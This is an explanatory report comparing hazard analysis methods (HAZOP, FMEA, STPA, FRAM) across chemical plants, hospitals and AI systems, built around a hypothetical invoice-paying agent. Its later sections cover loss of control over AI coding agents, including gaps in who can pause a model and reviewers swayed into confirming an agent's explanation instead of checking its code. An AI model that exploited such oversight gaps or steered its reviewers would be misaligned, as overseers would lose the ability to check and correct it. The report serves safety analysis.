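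Qi and colleagues illustrated HILLS on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an image-recognition model to find its dock. At the system level, combining the guideword NO with "action" describes a vehicle that does nothing while the current pushes it off course, perhaps because the camera has stopped sending data. One remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound. At the lifecycle level, combining WRONG with "label" describes mislabeled training images, which lead to a model that recognizes objects poorly. Such problems cannot cause an accident directly, so Qi and colleagues call them latent hazards, and they try to trace how problems at one level cause problems at another. They suggest looking for matching guidewords. For example, "no localisation" at one level might explain "no action" at another. But they concede that choosing guidewords is subjective, and the links depend on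 analysts choosing the same words.

The lifecycle level is probably the most useful addition, because a diagram of the finished vehicle would not show who labeled the images. The inner level would be hard to apply to the invoice agent. An analyst can say that an early block of an image model should extract visual features, but nobody can say as specifically what each block of a large language model should do. The guideword WRONG is also a weak prompt, because it fits almost any element without suggesting how that element might go wrong.

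Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, takes a simpler approach. Chambers works in the science division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which funded the work, although the slides carry a notice that they do not necessarily reflect its policy. The example is a small self-driving vehicle that carries parts around a factory. A worksheet labeled "conceptual" uses five new guidewords:

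- MISINTERPRETATION: the vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space.
- OVERCONFIDENCE: it overestimates its clearance from an obstacle and attempts a risky maneuver.
- DRIFT: its performance degrades as its surroundings change.
- BIAS AMPLIFICATION: it is worse at detecting certain objects, such as dark ones.
- GENERALISATION FAILURE: it responds badly to an arrangement of obstacles it has not met before.

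DRIFT and OVERCONFIDENCE name problems that AI specialists already know about, whereas original guidewords such as MORE and REVERSE don't specify a cause. The newer words are therefore closer to a checklist. They should help a safety engineer who knows little about machine learning, but they are less likely to lead anyone to a kind of failure that specialists have not yet named.

Some of the new guidewords also overlap with the old set. For example, reading a floor as open space is already an OTHER THAN deviation. DRIFT adds more, because EARLY and LATE cover the timing of a single event, not a slow change over months. For the invoice agent, DRIFT would lead the team to ask what happens when suppliers adopt new invoice layouts or the developer replaces the model with a new version.

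The third proposal changes how the team uses the guidewords. In *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, Menon and Rainer (2025) present a family of methods called X-HAZOP, which emphasizes the discussion that follows a guideword over rote use of the words. In two workshops, 11 writers used a version designed for stories to critique one another's fiction, and most felt it helped their creativity. Another version, EHAZOP, is used to find ethical hazards. Five people with backgrounds in ethics, safety, architecture and narrative analysis tried it on Ari, an assistive robot with a touch screen.

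The participants ran out of time before finishing the grid, but still identified hazards such as loss of privacy and addiction to the robot. They also identified two hazards missing from typical published lists: erosion of the user's confidence, and a change in what the user associates with an activity once the robot is involved. All five considered the discussion after the guidewords the most useful part. They believed they would have missed several of the hazards without the method, but Menon and Rainer had no group working without guidewords to test that belief, and they describe the workshops as a proof of concept.

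### What is a general-purpose model supposed to do?

A guideword study looks for deviations from intended behavior, so it can be no better than its description of that behavior. The IEC calls an accurate and complete representation of the design a prerequisite. A language model has no such representation because its behavior comes from training.

Applying one guideword to two systems shows the problem. For the invoice agent, OTHER THAN joined to "the supplier's bank details" raises a definite question that a team can answer in a few minutes. For a general-purpose model, OTHER THAN joined to "a helpful answer" covers every unhelpful or harmful answer to every possible request, so the guideword no longer narrows the search and the team has to go back to brainstorming.

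Robots that take spoken orders have a similar problem. Automated hazard analysis usually starts from a fixed list of a robot's functions, such as "navigate" and "lift". *ARGOS* (2026) argues that this fails when the robot's behavior depends on users' instructions. For example, lifting a can and closing a microwave door might each be safe, but a robot asked to heat soup in its can could combine them and put metal in the microwave.

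One reply is to analyze each use instead of the model. Khlaaf recommends a separate risk assessment for every intended application, and compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. This works for the company with the invoice agent, but it doesn't much help the model's developer, who cannot list all the uses in advance.

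Developers could instead use the specifications that some of them publish for their models' behavior. These documents state an intent, but not precisely. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that required choosing between competing values. It found contradictory principles and ambiguous passages in the specifications. Models violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly with one another.

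That makes a specification a poor baseline for deciding whether a given answer is a deviation, but a team could still study the document itself. The IEC standard allows the parts under study to be clauses of a contract, and it recommends HAZOP for testing draft documents. For example, a team could apply AS WELL AS to a clause that requires the model to follow the deploying company's instructions, and ask what happens when a user gives a conflicting instruction. Chemical engineers also work from imperfect baselines. According to the standard, most written design intents cover only basic functions under normal conditions.

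A team can also measure deviations from what people expect, as EHAZOP does with guidewords for a function happening earlier, later, more or less than the user expects. The team needs somebody who can describe the users' expectations, but it doesn't need a specification. Suppose the clerk expects the agent to have checked the bank account, but the agent has checked only the purchase order. Applying LESS to "checking" exposes this dangerous misunderstanding, even though the agent is doing what its designers intended. The weakness of this approach is that people hold different expectations, and may have none about abilities they have never seen.

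Khlaaf stresses that a system can do harm while meeting its specification. The invoice agent's designers intended it to check each bill against the purchase order, but not to check whether the goods arrived. If a supplier ships nothing and sends a bill, the agent pays it without deviating from that intent. Under the standard, verifying the design intent is outside the scope of a HAZOP, although the study leader should make sure that the intent is accurate and correct before the study proceeds.

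A team may notice such a flaw anyway. Crawley reports that a team doing a HAZOP of a written procedure for adding chemicals to a batch unexpectedly concluded that the procedure itself was dangerous. A team studying the invoice agent might similarly notice the flaw if the payables manager heard the design intent read aloud and asked who checks the deliveries.

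## How much do structured studies in industry and medicine find?

Since the 1980s, a few researchers have tested structured studies of chemical plants, oil and gas facilities and hospitals against real accidents or against a second team's work. The studies tested against accidents identified roughly 55% to 70% of the causes or incidents. Two teams that studied the same process often had less than half of their findings in common.

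### Suokas's experiments with HAZOP

The most direct figures for HAZOP come from the dissertation by Suokas, in which analysts independently studied the same object in parallel. Caseley and colleagues report that HAZOP found 89% of the known hazards of the kinds it searches for (coverage) and 71% of the hazards behind real accidents (validity). Much of the difference probably comes from hazards that HAZOP doesn't look for. Suokas measured coverage against the findings of other safety methods, so the 89% doesn't account for hazards that both HAZOP and those methods missed.

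Reliability, the agreement between analysts, reached 100% for hazards in only one of three experiments. It fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted deviations (events that could lead to an accident) and "determining factors" (permanent pitfalls). Two teams studying the invoice agent might both list overpayment, while only one thinks of the faint decimal point (a deviation) or the clerk's month-end batch approvals (a determining factor). Missing such causes matters because most safeguards act on them.

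Caseley and colleagues report that the most experienced practitioner in one of the cases found the fewest hazards. In another case, the analysis missed over 40% of the hazards in one part of the system. Suokas traced many omissions to the search procedure, which resembles a rule of thumb more than an algorithm. Guidewords only hint at where to look, so different teams can find different hazards.

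### Would a study have foreseen real incidents?

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, started from incidents and worked backward. They collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from an accident database. They then asked which of the contributing causes four methods would have identified:

- HAZOP.
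- Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which takes each part of a machine or step of a process and asks how it could fail and with what effects.
- Action error analysis, which goes through a procedure and asks what happens if the operator gets each action wrong.
- The management oversight and risk tree, a long chart of possible failings in an organization and its safeguards.

The proportion was 0.55 for all causes, 0.66 for physical causes, 0.49 for human causes and 0.33 for causes in management and the flow of information.

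Suokas and Pyy judged what these studies would have found, rather than having teams carry them out, and they already knew what had gone wrong. Hindsight makes most causes look easy to find, so a real team with no accident report to work from could well do worse. The ranking of physical, human and management causes is probably more reliable than the numbers.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) applied the same test to studies that hospital teams had actually carried out. It compared two teams' FMEAs of the use of two antibiotics with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common type of incident in the reports. The teams left out this type even though they met in 2009, after the incidents had happened, and some members may have known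 about them.

Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, tested an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British cancer center. The analysis listed 36 failure modes, which covered 25 of the 38 incidents staff had reported over two years. Of the 13 incidents it missed, six were delays, three were problems with appointment times, two were failures to take an image, one was a failure to tell a patient about a change in treatment, and one was a technical fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

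| Test | Method | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Suokas, as quoted by Caseley and colleagues | HAZOP | 71% of hazards in accident reports |
| Suokas and Pyy | Four methods, hypothetical studies | 55% of contributing causes |
| Shebl and colleagues | FMEA by two teams | 13 of 22 incidents (59%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | FMEA | 25 of 38 incidents (66%) |
| An earlier radiotherapy study that Gilmore and Rowbottom cite | FMEA | 20 of 33 incidents (61%) |

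The percentages are surprisingly close, given that they measure different things. They also depend on how loosely the team worded its list, since a list of five very vague entries could score 100% without being useful. One of the radiotherapy entries, a planner producing an undeliverable plan, covers many different errors, and five entries accounted for 18 of the 25 incidents that the list covered.

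Incident reports are a poor sample too. Staff at the cancer center reported incidents voluntarily, and none of the 38 reports came from a doctor, so mistakes in doctors' decisions may be missing. But the incidents that the FMEA missed were mostly minor. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, suggest that completeness can also be measured as the share of expected loss that an analysis finds. On that measure, the radiotherapy team would probably have scored above 66%.

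### Do two teams write the same list?

The two teams that studied the antibiotics worked in the same hospital trust, used the same method and examined the same process. Each listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures, of which the teams had found 83 between them. The teams also scored the failures very differently, so they would have fixed different ones first.

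Potts and colleagues varied both the method and the team in their study of the clinic for patients taking warfarin. One group used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a leader asks questions such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?" at each step of the work. The other used a healthcare version of FMEA. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods before. The same two facilitators led both sessions on the same day.

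| | SWIFT | FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of session | 2 hours | 6 hours, with lunch |
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

Even counting partial matches, fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other. The lists differed even on serious risks. The FMEA group identified 12 risks as the most serious, including recording the wrong dose. None of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match.

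Each method had only one session, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement came from the methods, the people or the extra four hours. The facilitators could have carried ideas from the morning session into the next one, but that would have made the lists more alike. The extra time yielded fairly few additional risks, although the FMEA group spent some of it rating risks and deciding which to pursue.

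The overlap also varied from step to step. For the blood test, each group listed five risks, and four of the five had a full match. For scheduling appointments, one group listed five risks and the other listed 13, and none fully matched. Teams may agree more easily about a short physical task than about work that passes through several people and computer systems, and the invoice agent's work is more like scheduling.

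Neither workshop's list overlapped much with what the clinic already knew from incident investigations, staff interviews and regular safety meetings. Apart from the gaps in communication with family doctors and in needle safety, both lists largely left out the choice and checking of the blood-testing machines, which the clinic's board had discussed at length. Neither list mentioned that a patient's paper record might disagree with the electronic one.

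Two lists of similar length can still be very different. The antibiotic teams' lists were the same length but had only a third of their entries in common. Gilmore and Rowbottom mention three centers that separately analyzed a form of radiosurgery and found 135, 104 and 131 failure modes, but these similar counts don't show that the centers found the same failures. Agreement may be better in chemical plants, where teams have detailed drawings. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute says that in its own trials, two equally expert HAZOP teams each missed only 5% of the other's major scenarios.

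### What the lists leave out

HAZOP teams tend to examine a plant in normal operation. Taylor and colleagues saw what this misses when a Danish company was designing a methanol distillation unit. A HAZOP of the design led to 12 changes. The team then went through the operating procedure step by step, asking what would happen if the operator acted too early, too late, in the wrong direction or on the wrong object. This action error analysis led to 23 changes, and most of the new problems involved procedures. The unit worked in batches, so normal operation changed from one stage to the next, and the team had no operating procedures during the HAZOP. The team also knew the design better by the time of the second analysis, which gave that analysis an advantage.

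Start-up, shutdown and maintenance are similarly neglected. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, surveyed ten offshore operating companies, found that they differed in how far they examined these activities separately from normal running, and considered some companies' procedures deficient. Process Improvement Institute, which sells a remedy, says that more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited neglect these activities. The Finnish incidents offer some support for this claim, because maintenance errors were among the causes that Suokas and Pyy thought hardest to identify.

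The invoice agent's four steps also describe an ordinary day. A team that studies only those steps has no reason to ask what the agent does the morning after an outage, when it has 300 unread emails, or while the company is moving its supplier records to a new system.

In the hospital FMEAs, both antibiotic teams also overlooked missed doses, and the radiotherapy team overlooked delays and missed images. Gilmore and Rowbottom noticed that their discussions had centered on mistaken actions, with little about actions that nobody took. They suspect the scoring is the cause, because an FMEA team rates how severe each failure is, and a delay seldom causes measurable injury. They suggest asking at every step what ensures that the step happens. A HAZOP team would have had to consider NO and LATE anyway, which is an advantage of a fixed set of guidewords. If the company scored the invoice agent's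 failures by money lost, it could easily overlook a supplier that stops delivering because it wasn't paid.

Human errors are harder to list when they follow from a misunderstanding. Suokas and Pyy put misdiagnosis of the plant's state among the most difficult causes to identify, along with design errors. An analyst can list the ways an operator might press the wrong button, but an operator who believes that a full tank is empty may press all the right buttons for an empty tank, so no single step looks like a slip.

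Structured studies tend to describe causes in management and information only in general terms. Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to cover these causes broadly, but less often to identify what mattered in a specific incident. A study of the invoice agent might list "insufficient oversight", for example, without recording that the clerk approves 200 payments on the last afternoon of the month, which is the detail someone would need to decide what to change. Sometimes such causes are left out altogether because they don't fit the format. The FMEA group at the warfarin clinic discussed how well patients understand their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the process and left it out of the final results.

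Interactions are easy to miss because HAZOP and FMEA both examine a system one piece at a time. MacGregor's *Results Matter* gives an example from oil and gas. Teams that have considered the failure of each pump and valve tend to assume they have covered a power failure, but a power failure stops several pumps at once. The invoice agent's $9,800 payment for a $98 repair is a similar case. A misread decimal point, a purchase order that covers a whole year and a $10,000 approval limit would each look tolerable in its own row of a worksheet.

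Seligmann, Zhao and colleagues, in *Comparing capability of scenario hazard identification methods*, note that interactions between people, equipment and procedures often contribute to major accidents. They propose a way to measure how well a method's results cover these interactions, but have illustrated it only on the start-up of one heat exchanger. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, reviewed three decades of attempts to improve HAZOP and FMEA and concluded that neither guarantees completeness. Leveson goes further and objects to methods built around failing components, which led her to a different kind of analysis.

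### Did the method fail, or the people using it?

When a HAZOP misses a hazard, engineers usually blame an inexperienced leader or a lack of support from management. Some evidence supports this. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009), which draws on investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board, says that companies keep misapplying the techniques and so leave hazards undetected. MacGregor cites a count from the same work, in which failure to identify credible causes was the most frequent contributing factor across 21 major accidents between 1998 and 2008.

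MacGregor thinks HAZOP itself is partly to blame, and promotes an alternative in which the leader follows the flow through the plant and lists possible failures before the team meets. Three HAZOPs of oil and gas facilities listed 822 causes, while MacGregor's method listed 1,682 for the same facilities. However, MacGregor has an interest in the result, and for two of the facilities the second list was the leader's preparation, with no team meeting. A longer list of causes also does not necessarily contain more real dangers. MacGregor's method still missed 95 causes that the HAZOP of the largest facility had listed.

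The details of what the HAZOPs missed are more useful than the totals. Two of the three teams never considered a fire, which is a shortcut, since the method allows them to. This shortcut seems to be common, as a 2025 article from AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists undocumented fire scenarios among ten common misses in plant reviews. By contrast, MacGregor argues that hand-operated valves left in the wrong position are inherently hard to describe under any one deviation, so even a careful team could miss them.

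Fatigue may reduce what a HAZOP finds, but the evidence is mixed. At one facility the HAZOP team listed 23 distinct causes for the first section and only two for the last, while MacGregor's method produced 24 and ten. MacGregor suggests that the team was tired or running out of time, although the HAZOP at the second facility showed no such decline. Rushton and colleagues point out that the same scenario can come up under several guidewords. This gives the team a second chance to notice it, but it also makes the work tedious, and bored people propose fewer causes.

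The question of blame matters less to a company choosing a method than to the method's defenders. If most teams skip start-up because the full procedure takes too long, the company should expect its own HAZOP team to skip it too, unless someone sets aside the time.

Who leads the study also makes a difference. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) examined 16 HAZOPs of similar oil and gas facilities in Indonesia, comparing the safeguards in each worksheet with those on the plant's drawings. Completeness varied significantly with the leader's experience and with how consistently the team applied the method, and it tended to improve when teams revisited older studies. This seems to conflict with Suokas's result, in which an experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards, but one person is a small sample. The Indonesian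 study counted safeguards, not hazards, but a team that overlooks a valve on its drawings will probably overlook less visible things too.

Some of the remedies take little effort. In an early HAZOP, Taylor and colleagues recorded nine possible disturbances in a set of distillation equipment. For a later design with corresponding equipment, they used worksheets preprinted with common causes and recorded 19. Practice must explain some of the increase, but they noticed that the printed causes helped most toward the end of a long session, when imagination and patience were running low. More time probably helps too. *A group-based hands-on seminar*, a 2026 account of FMEA training in radiotherapy, reports that short discussions captured mainly the common failures.

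Incident reports can fill some of the gaps later. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a reporting system that shows staff the list of failure modes when they report an incident. In a trial of more than 15 months, the reports helped analysts identify 16 failure modes that the original FMEA had overlooked. The invoice agent's company could treat every payment a supplier disputes as an incident report and check it against its list of threats, though it would learn of each new threat only after something had gone wrong.

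A team can also identify a hazard and then lose track of it. Shortly before the Danish distillation unit started up, a simple check showed that a single fault in the controller could open the valve at the bottom of the kettle at any time and release boiling methanol. The team had already identified the general problem, but the note asking for a remedy was ambiguous, and some partial fixes had made the matter look settled. Taylor and colleagues concluded that a team should analyze every solution again after adopting it. In this case, that happened only in the last days of testing.

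## What does an analysis of control loops find in AI systems?

HAZOP and FMEA teams look for ways part of a system could fail or depart from its design. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) because accidents also happen when every part works as designed. An STPA team studies who or what gives commands, what information those controllers act on, and whether the commands arrive in time. Researchers have used STPA to find plausible problems in AI products and companies that tests of a model alone would miss. It is much less clear whether STPA finds more real hazards than other structured methods.

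### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), describes a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and they warmed it with liquid ethylbenzene. Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The two reacted, and gas built up. Liquid in a separation vessel also rose too high, so an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare to keep the liquid out. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

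The automatic system and the pressure relief valves had worked as designed. The operators' actions also made sense given what they knew. They had no training in starting up the plant, expected alarms and pressure swings, and thought the reactor was starting too slowly, so they added heat. They had no indication of how quickly the temperature was rising. Leveson complains that most accident reports label such actions as human failures and stop there.

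She argues that software makes these accidents more important because it usually causes harm by doing exactly what its developers intended, in circumstances they did not foresee.

The invoice agent could have an accident of this kind. Suppose a supplier phones to complain about an unpaid bill for $6,000, and the clerk pays it at once through the bank's website. The agent can't see the bank's records, so the next morning it finds the invoice still open and schedules a payment. The company has then paid twice, even though the clerk, the agent and the bank all did their jobs.

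A HAZOP team might well think of this, since applying the guideword MORE to "payment" suggests a double payment. Leveson acknowledges that HAZOP covers deviations as well as failures, and calls it very powerful. But she complains that HAZOP teams still overlook flaws in the intended design, such as a decision-maker never receiving information they need.

### STPA's four steps

The analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the invoice agent, one loss is money, and one hazard is a scheduled payment to somebody the company does not owe. They then turn the hazard into a constraint that the system must never have such a payment scheduled. Carlucci and colleagues, who applied STPA to an AI company, add two more constraints for each hazard, one on detecting it and returning to safety, and one on recovering after a loss. For the invoice agent,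 these would require catching a wrong payment before the bank sends it and having a way to get the money back if it has gone.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with commands going down and feedback coming up. The finance manager sets the approval limit, the clerk approves or refuses payments, and the agent schedules them. The clerk's feedback is whatever the approval screen shows. Each controller has a process model, meaning its beliefs about the thing it controls. If the clerk believes the agent checks account numbers against the supplier record, but it doesn't, the clerk's process model is wrong.

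In the third step, the analysts take each command and look for situations in which it would be unsafe. Approving a payment is the clerk's job, so the command itself is not a hazard. It becomes an unsafe control action only in a particular context. STPA has four types:

| Type | Example for "the clerk approves a payment" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The clerk does not approve a valid bill before its due date | The supplier stops delivering |
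| Given | The clerk approves a payment to an account that isn't the supplier's | A stranger gets the money |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The clerk approves before the agent has checked the purchase order | The company pays for goods it never ordered |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The clerk gives a supplier standing approval, which continues after the contract ends | The company pays for a service it no longer receives |

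These types work as guidewords for commands. "Not given" resembles NO, and the third type covers EARLY, LATE, BEFORE and AFTER. "Given" is the weakest prompt because it does not suggest what would make a routine approval dangerous. An analyst who has never heard of a fraudster changing a supplier's account number could easily leave that entry blank. The fourth type seldom applies to commands that take effect all at once, and its column is empty in Carlucci and colleagues' table of seven commands.

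The last step is to find scenarios that explain each unsafe control action, or that lead to the hazard even though the controller acts correctly. Carlucci and colleagues used a version with four questions, which follow the command and its feedback around the loop. For the payment to the wrong account, the answers might be:

1. The clerk has the right information but decides badly. The screen shows the new account number, but the clerk assumes that the agent has checked it.
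2. The clerk's information is wrong, late or missing. The screen shows the supplier's name and the amount, but not the account.
3. The clerk gives the right command, but it does not get through. The clerk spots the mistake and cancels the payment, but the message goes to a mailbox that nobody reads.
4. The command arrives, but the system doesn't respond as expected. The agent receives the cancellation after the bank has sent the money.

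Each answer suggests a different remedy. Adding the account number to the screen would help with only the second of the four scenarios.

### An AI company that uses its own agents

Carlucci and colleagues chose a setting where mistakes could be serious, a company that develops frontier AI and lets coding agents change its internal software. They define loss of control there as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

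They decided against HAZOP because it assumes well-defined parts with a clear design intent and does not allow for parts of the system working against its operators. They rejected fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of failures, because control might be lost gradually with no initial failure. They also could not estimate probabilities, because no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened.

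The case against HAZOP is weaker than it looks. A language model has no clear design intent, but a company's procedure for reviewing the model's code does, and a HAZOP team could study that procedure. HAZOP assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the safeguards, but Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that one of the methods they chose assumes this too.

That method is the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which analysts look for how ordinary variations in the work of several people or programs could combine to cause harm. The other method used alongside STPA was Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), in which analysts read a description of how an organization is supposed to run and look for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback.

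No AI company publishes such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a typical company. They drew on safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' risk reports, and laws. They then turned it into a control structure with 21 rows, each with a controller, a command, the thing it controls and the feedback. The STECA found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Four of the commands have no named owner:

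- maintaining the rules on which sensitive internal resources the model can access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use of the model, and summarizing it every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting use of the model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires the quarterly summaries and incident reports, so an outsider might expect to be able to find out who is responsible for them.

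Carlucci and colleagues also found that a senior safety officer can widen a deployment by authorizing temporary internal use before an audit is complete, but they found no counterpart with authority to narrow one. This slightly overstates the gap, because in their own table the same officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. However, nobody is named as having the power to restrict use that the company has already approved. The invoice company could have the same problem if the finance manager raised the approval limit to $20,000 for a busy month and nobody was responsible for lowering it afterward.

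These are gaps in public documents, and Carlucci and colleagues say the companies may have people in these roles without disclosing it. A company could close several of the gaps by publishing a list of job titles, without becoming any safer. But in writing the list, it might discover an important safety problem, such as having nobody who can pause the model.

The STPA covered seven commands given by a safety team, a software engineer and the coding agent, and identified 22 unsafe control actions. In one, the safety team stops an agent only after it has produced harmful output. The delay might come from a slow decision procedure or from a warning that takes too long to reach the team. The analysis used a language model to draft candidates and produced about 250 scenarios, which were so specific that Carlucci and colleagues merged them into 35 types. The merged list is readable but much vaguer,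 with types such as "diffusion of responsibility" and "expertise gap" that would apply equally well to a hospital or an airport.

The FRAM results are more specific to AI. Carlucci and colleagues describe four ways in which well-designed safeguards could weaken through ordinary use:

- Rules, reviews and permissions all loosen over time, because they are under the same pressure to save effort.
- The company switches to a new model overnight, while its safeguards remain adjusted to the old one.
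- Code written by the agent accumulates until it becomes the standard for judging the agent's later code.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and end up confirming the explanation instead of checking the code.

The last of these could easily happen to the clerk. If the agent adds a note to each large invoice saying "known supplier, matches purchase order", the clerk will probably look for signs that the note is right. More time per invoice might not help, since Carlucci and colleagues expect even a careful reviewer to be influenced.

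These findings are hypothetical, since the analysis did not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in practice. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how people are supposed to work. They also kept the models simple to make them manageable and did not rank the hazards. Other analysts could reach different results from the same documents, so Carlucci and colleagues present theirs as one defensible application of each method.

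### Medical systems, image generators and loss of control

Other researchers had better access to the systems they studied. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three kinds of machine learning:

- a simple statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies
- a system that learns to adjust insulin doses for people with diabetes
- image generators that artists use for storyboards

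They spoke to people who develop such systems and, for the image generators, to artists as well.

For the sepsis model, the analysis can find hazards that a test of the model alone can miss. Even if the model's accuracy is acceptable, a baby could die because a doctor trusts a wrong alert or misunderstands a correct one. The alert is only feedback if doctors can ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the model in effect controls the doctors. The same could happen to the clerk at the invoice company if refusing a payment meant writing a justification and approving one took a single click.

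Rismani and colleagues found that STPA's steps worked for all three systems with some changes. They included losses that safety engineers rarely consider, such as loss of privacy or creativity. They also looked for scenarios in which a model's abilities change after retraining or an update and the safeguards do not keep up. Finally, they studied how developers build a system as well as how people use it. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey of earlier work, found that most studies considered only what happens after deployment. Such a study would probably miss that the makers of a training dataset never talk to the people who use it.

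The method describes every relationship as control and feedback, which Rismani and colleagues say makes it hard to capture shared decisions and social influence. For example, if the clerk approves a doubtful invoice because a friend in purchasing vouches for the supplier, the control diagram has no obvious place for the friend. More access would not fix this limitation.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use STPA to clarify what people mean by losing control of AI. Some researchers mean an AI escaping from a laboratory, while others mean a gradual dependence on machines. In Leveson's theory, control is lost whenever a system goes outside its safety constraints, so one framework can cover both. Barrett and colleagues connect each part of the control loop to characteristics of AI that could make that part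 fail. This gives analysts prompts for examining the controller's decisions, its beliefs, the commands, the feedback and the delays.

The definition is very broad, though. By this standard, the company loses control when its agent pays a bill twice and regains it when the supplier returns the money. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Barrett and colleagues quote, reserves the term for AI that operates outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Analyzing ordinary control problems may reveal little about that case. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts cover a simple system in operation and do not yet fully address groups of agents, AI that modifies itself, or systems with no single controller. They leave aside whether an AI's goals match its developers' intentions, and consider it an open question whether the framework could apply to AI more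 capable than people.

### Does STPA find more than other methods?

Mylius (2025) reported in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that STPA identified causes that unstructured analysis may miss. The findings of Carlucci and colleagues also go beyond what tests of a model would reveal, but that is to be expected, because such tests cannot show who can pause the model. A company choosing a method needs to know how STPA compares with a HAZOP, an FMEA or a good workshop on the same system.

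In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) compared FMEA and STPA by applying both to an image generator at three stages: preparation of the training data, integration with other software, and use by an artist. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 22 | 22 |
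| Combining the models | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals mean little, because the lists were not meant to be complete and their items are of different kinds. Both analyses showed that a filter for removing foreign words from the training data might also remove new English words, including slang from particular social groups. Only the STPA covered problems between teams, such as the ethics specialists sending their requirements too late for the engineers to use them. The FMEA was especially thorough on the individual steps of a process.

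The same person led both analyses, which weakens the comparison because ideas from one could carry over to the other. Sharing a leader keeps the analysts' skill equal, but it also hides how much two independent teams would have disagreed. No one on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had more control over the conditions. They divided 21 students into three groups and gave them three systems to analyze: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once each, on a different system each time. These were the averages:

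| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all listed safety requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", but it doesn't measure the share of real hazards found. They divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three. The shares add up to 100%, so they probably counted a requirement twice when two groups found it. The figures therefore seem to show only how long each list was, and padding a list would raise its share. STPA's lists were 36% longer than FMEA's and took 23% more time, so students using STPA wrote about 10% more requirements per minute.

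The second row is harder to inflate, because a hundred requirements of one type count only once. But Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took the types partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws. STPA directs analysts toward those flaws, so it had an advantage.

Other researchers' comparisons have reached different conclusions. Sulaman and colleagues compared an FMEA of a forward collision avoidance system with an earlier STPA of the same system and found similar results. For systems that depend heavily on software, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* finds STPA preferable to functional hazard analysis, which starts from a system's functions.

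The number of items on a list also depends on how finely the analysts divide them. Carlucci and colleagues' 250 scenarios and 35 types are the same findings counted in two ways. A company that chose the method with the longest list could therefore be choosing the team that merged the fewest items.

Real incidents are a better test. In 2022, Jamal and colleagues compared STPA with HAZOP at a fertilizer plant, in a study that Leveson considers the most scientific comparison of the two. Both teams were experts with over a decade of experience, and neither knew what had later gone wrong at the plant. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed the need to shut off a gas valve when another unit tripped. Failure to shut it had contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team anticipated the causes with less than half the people and time.

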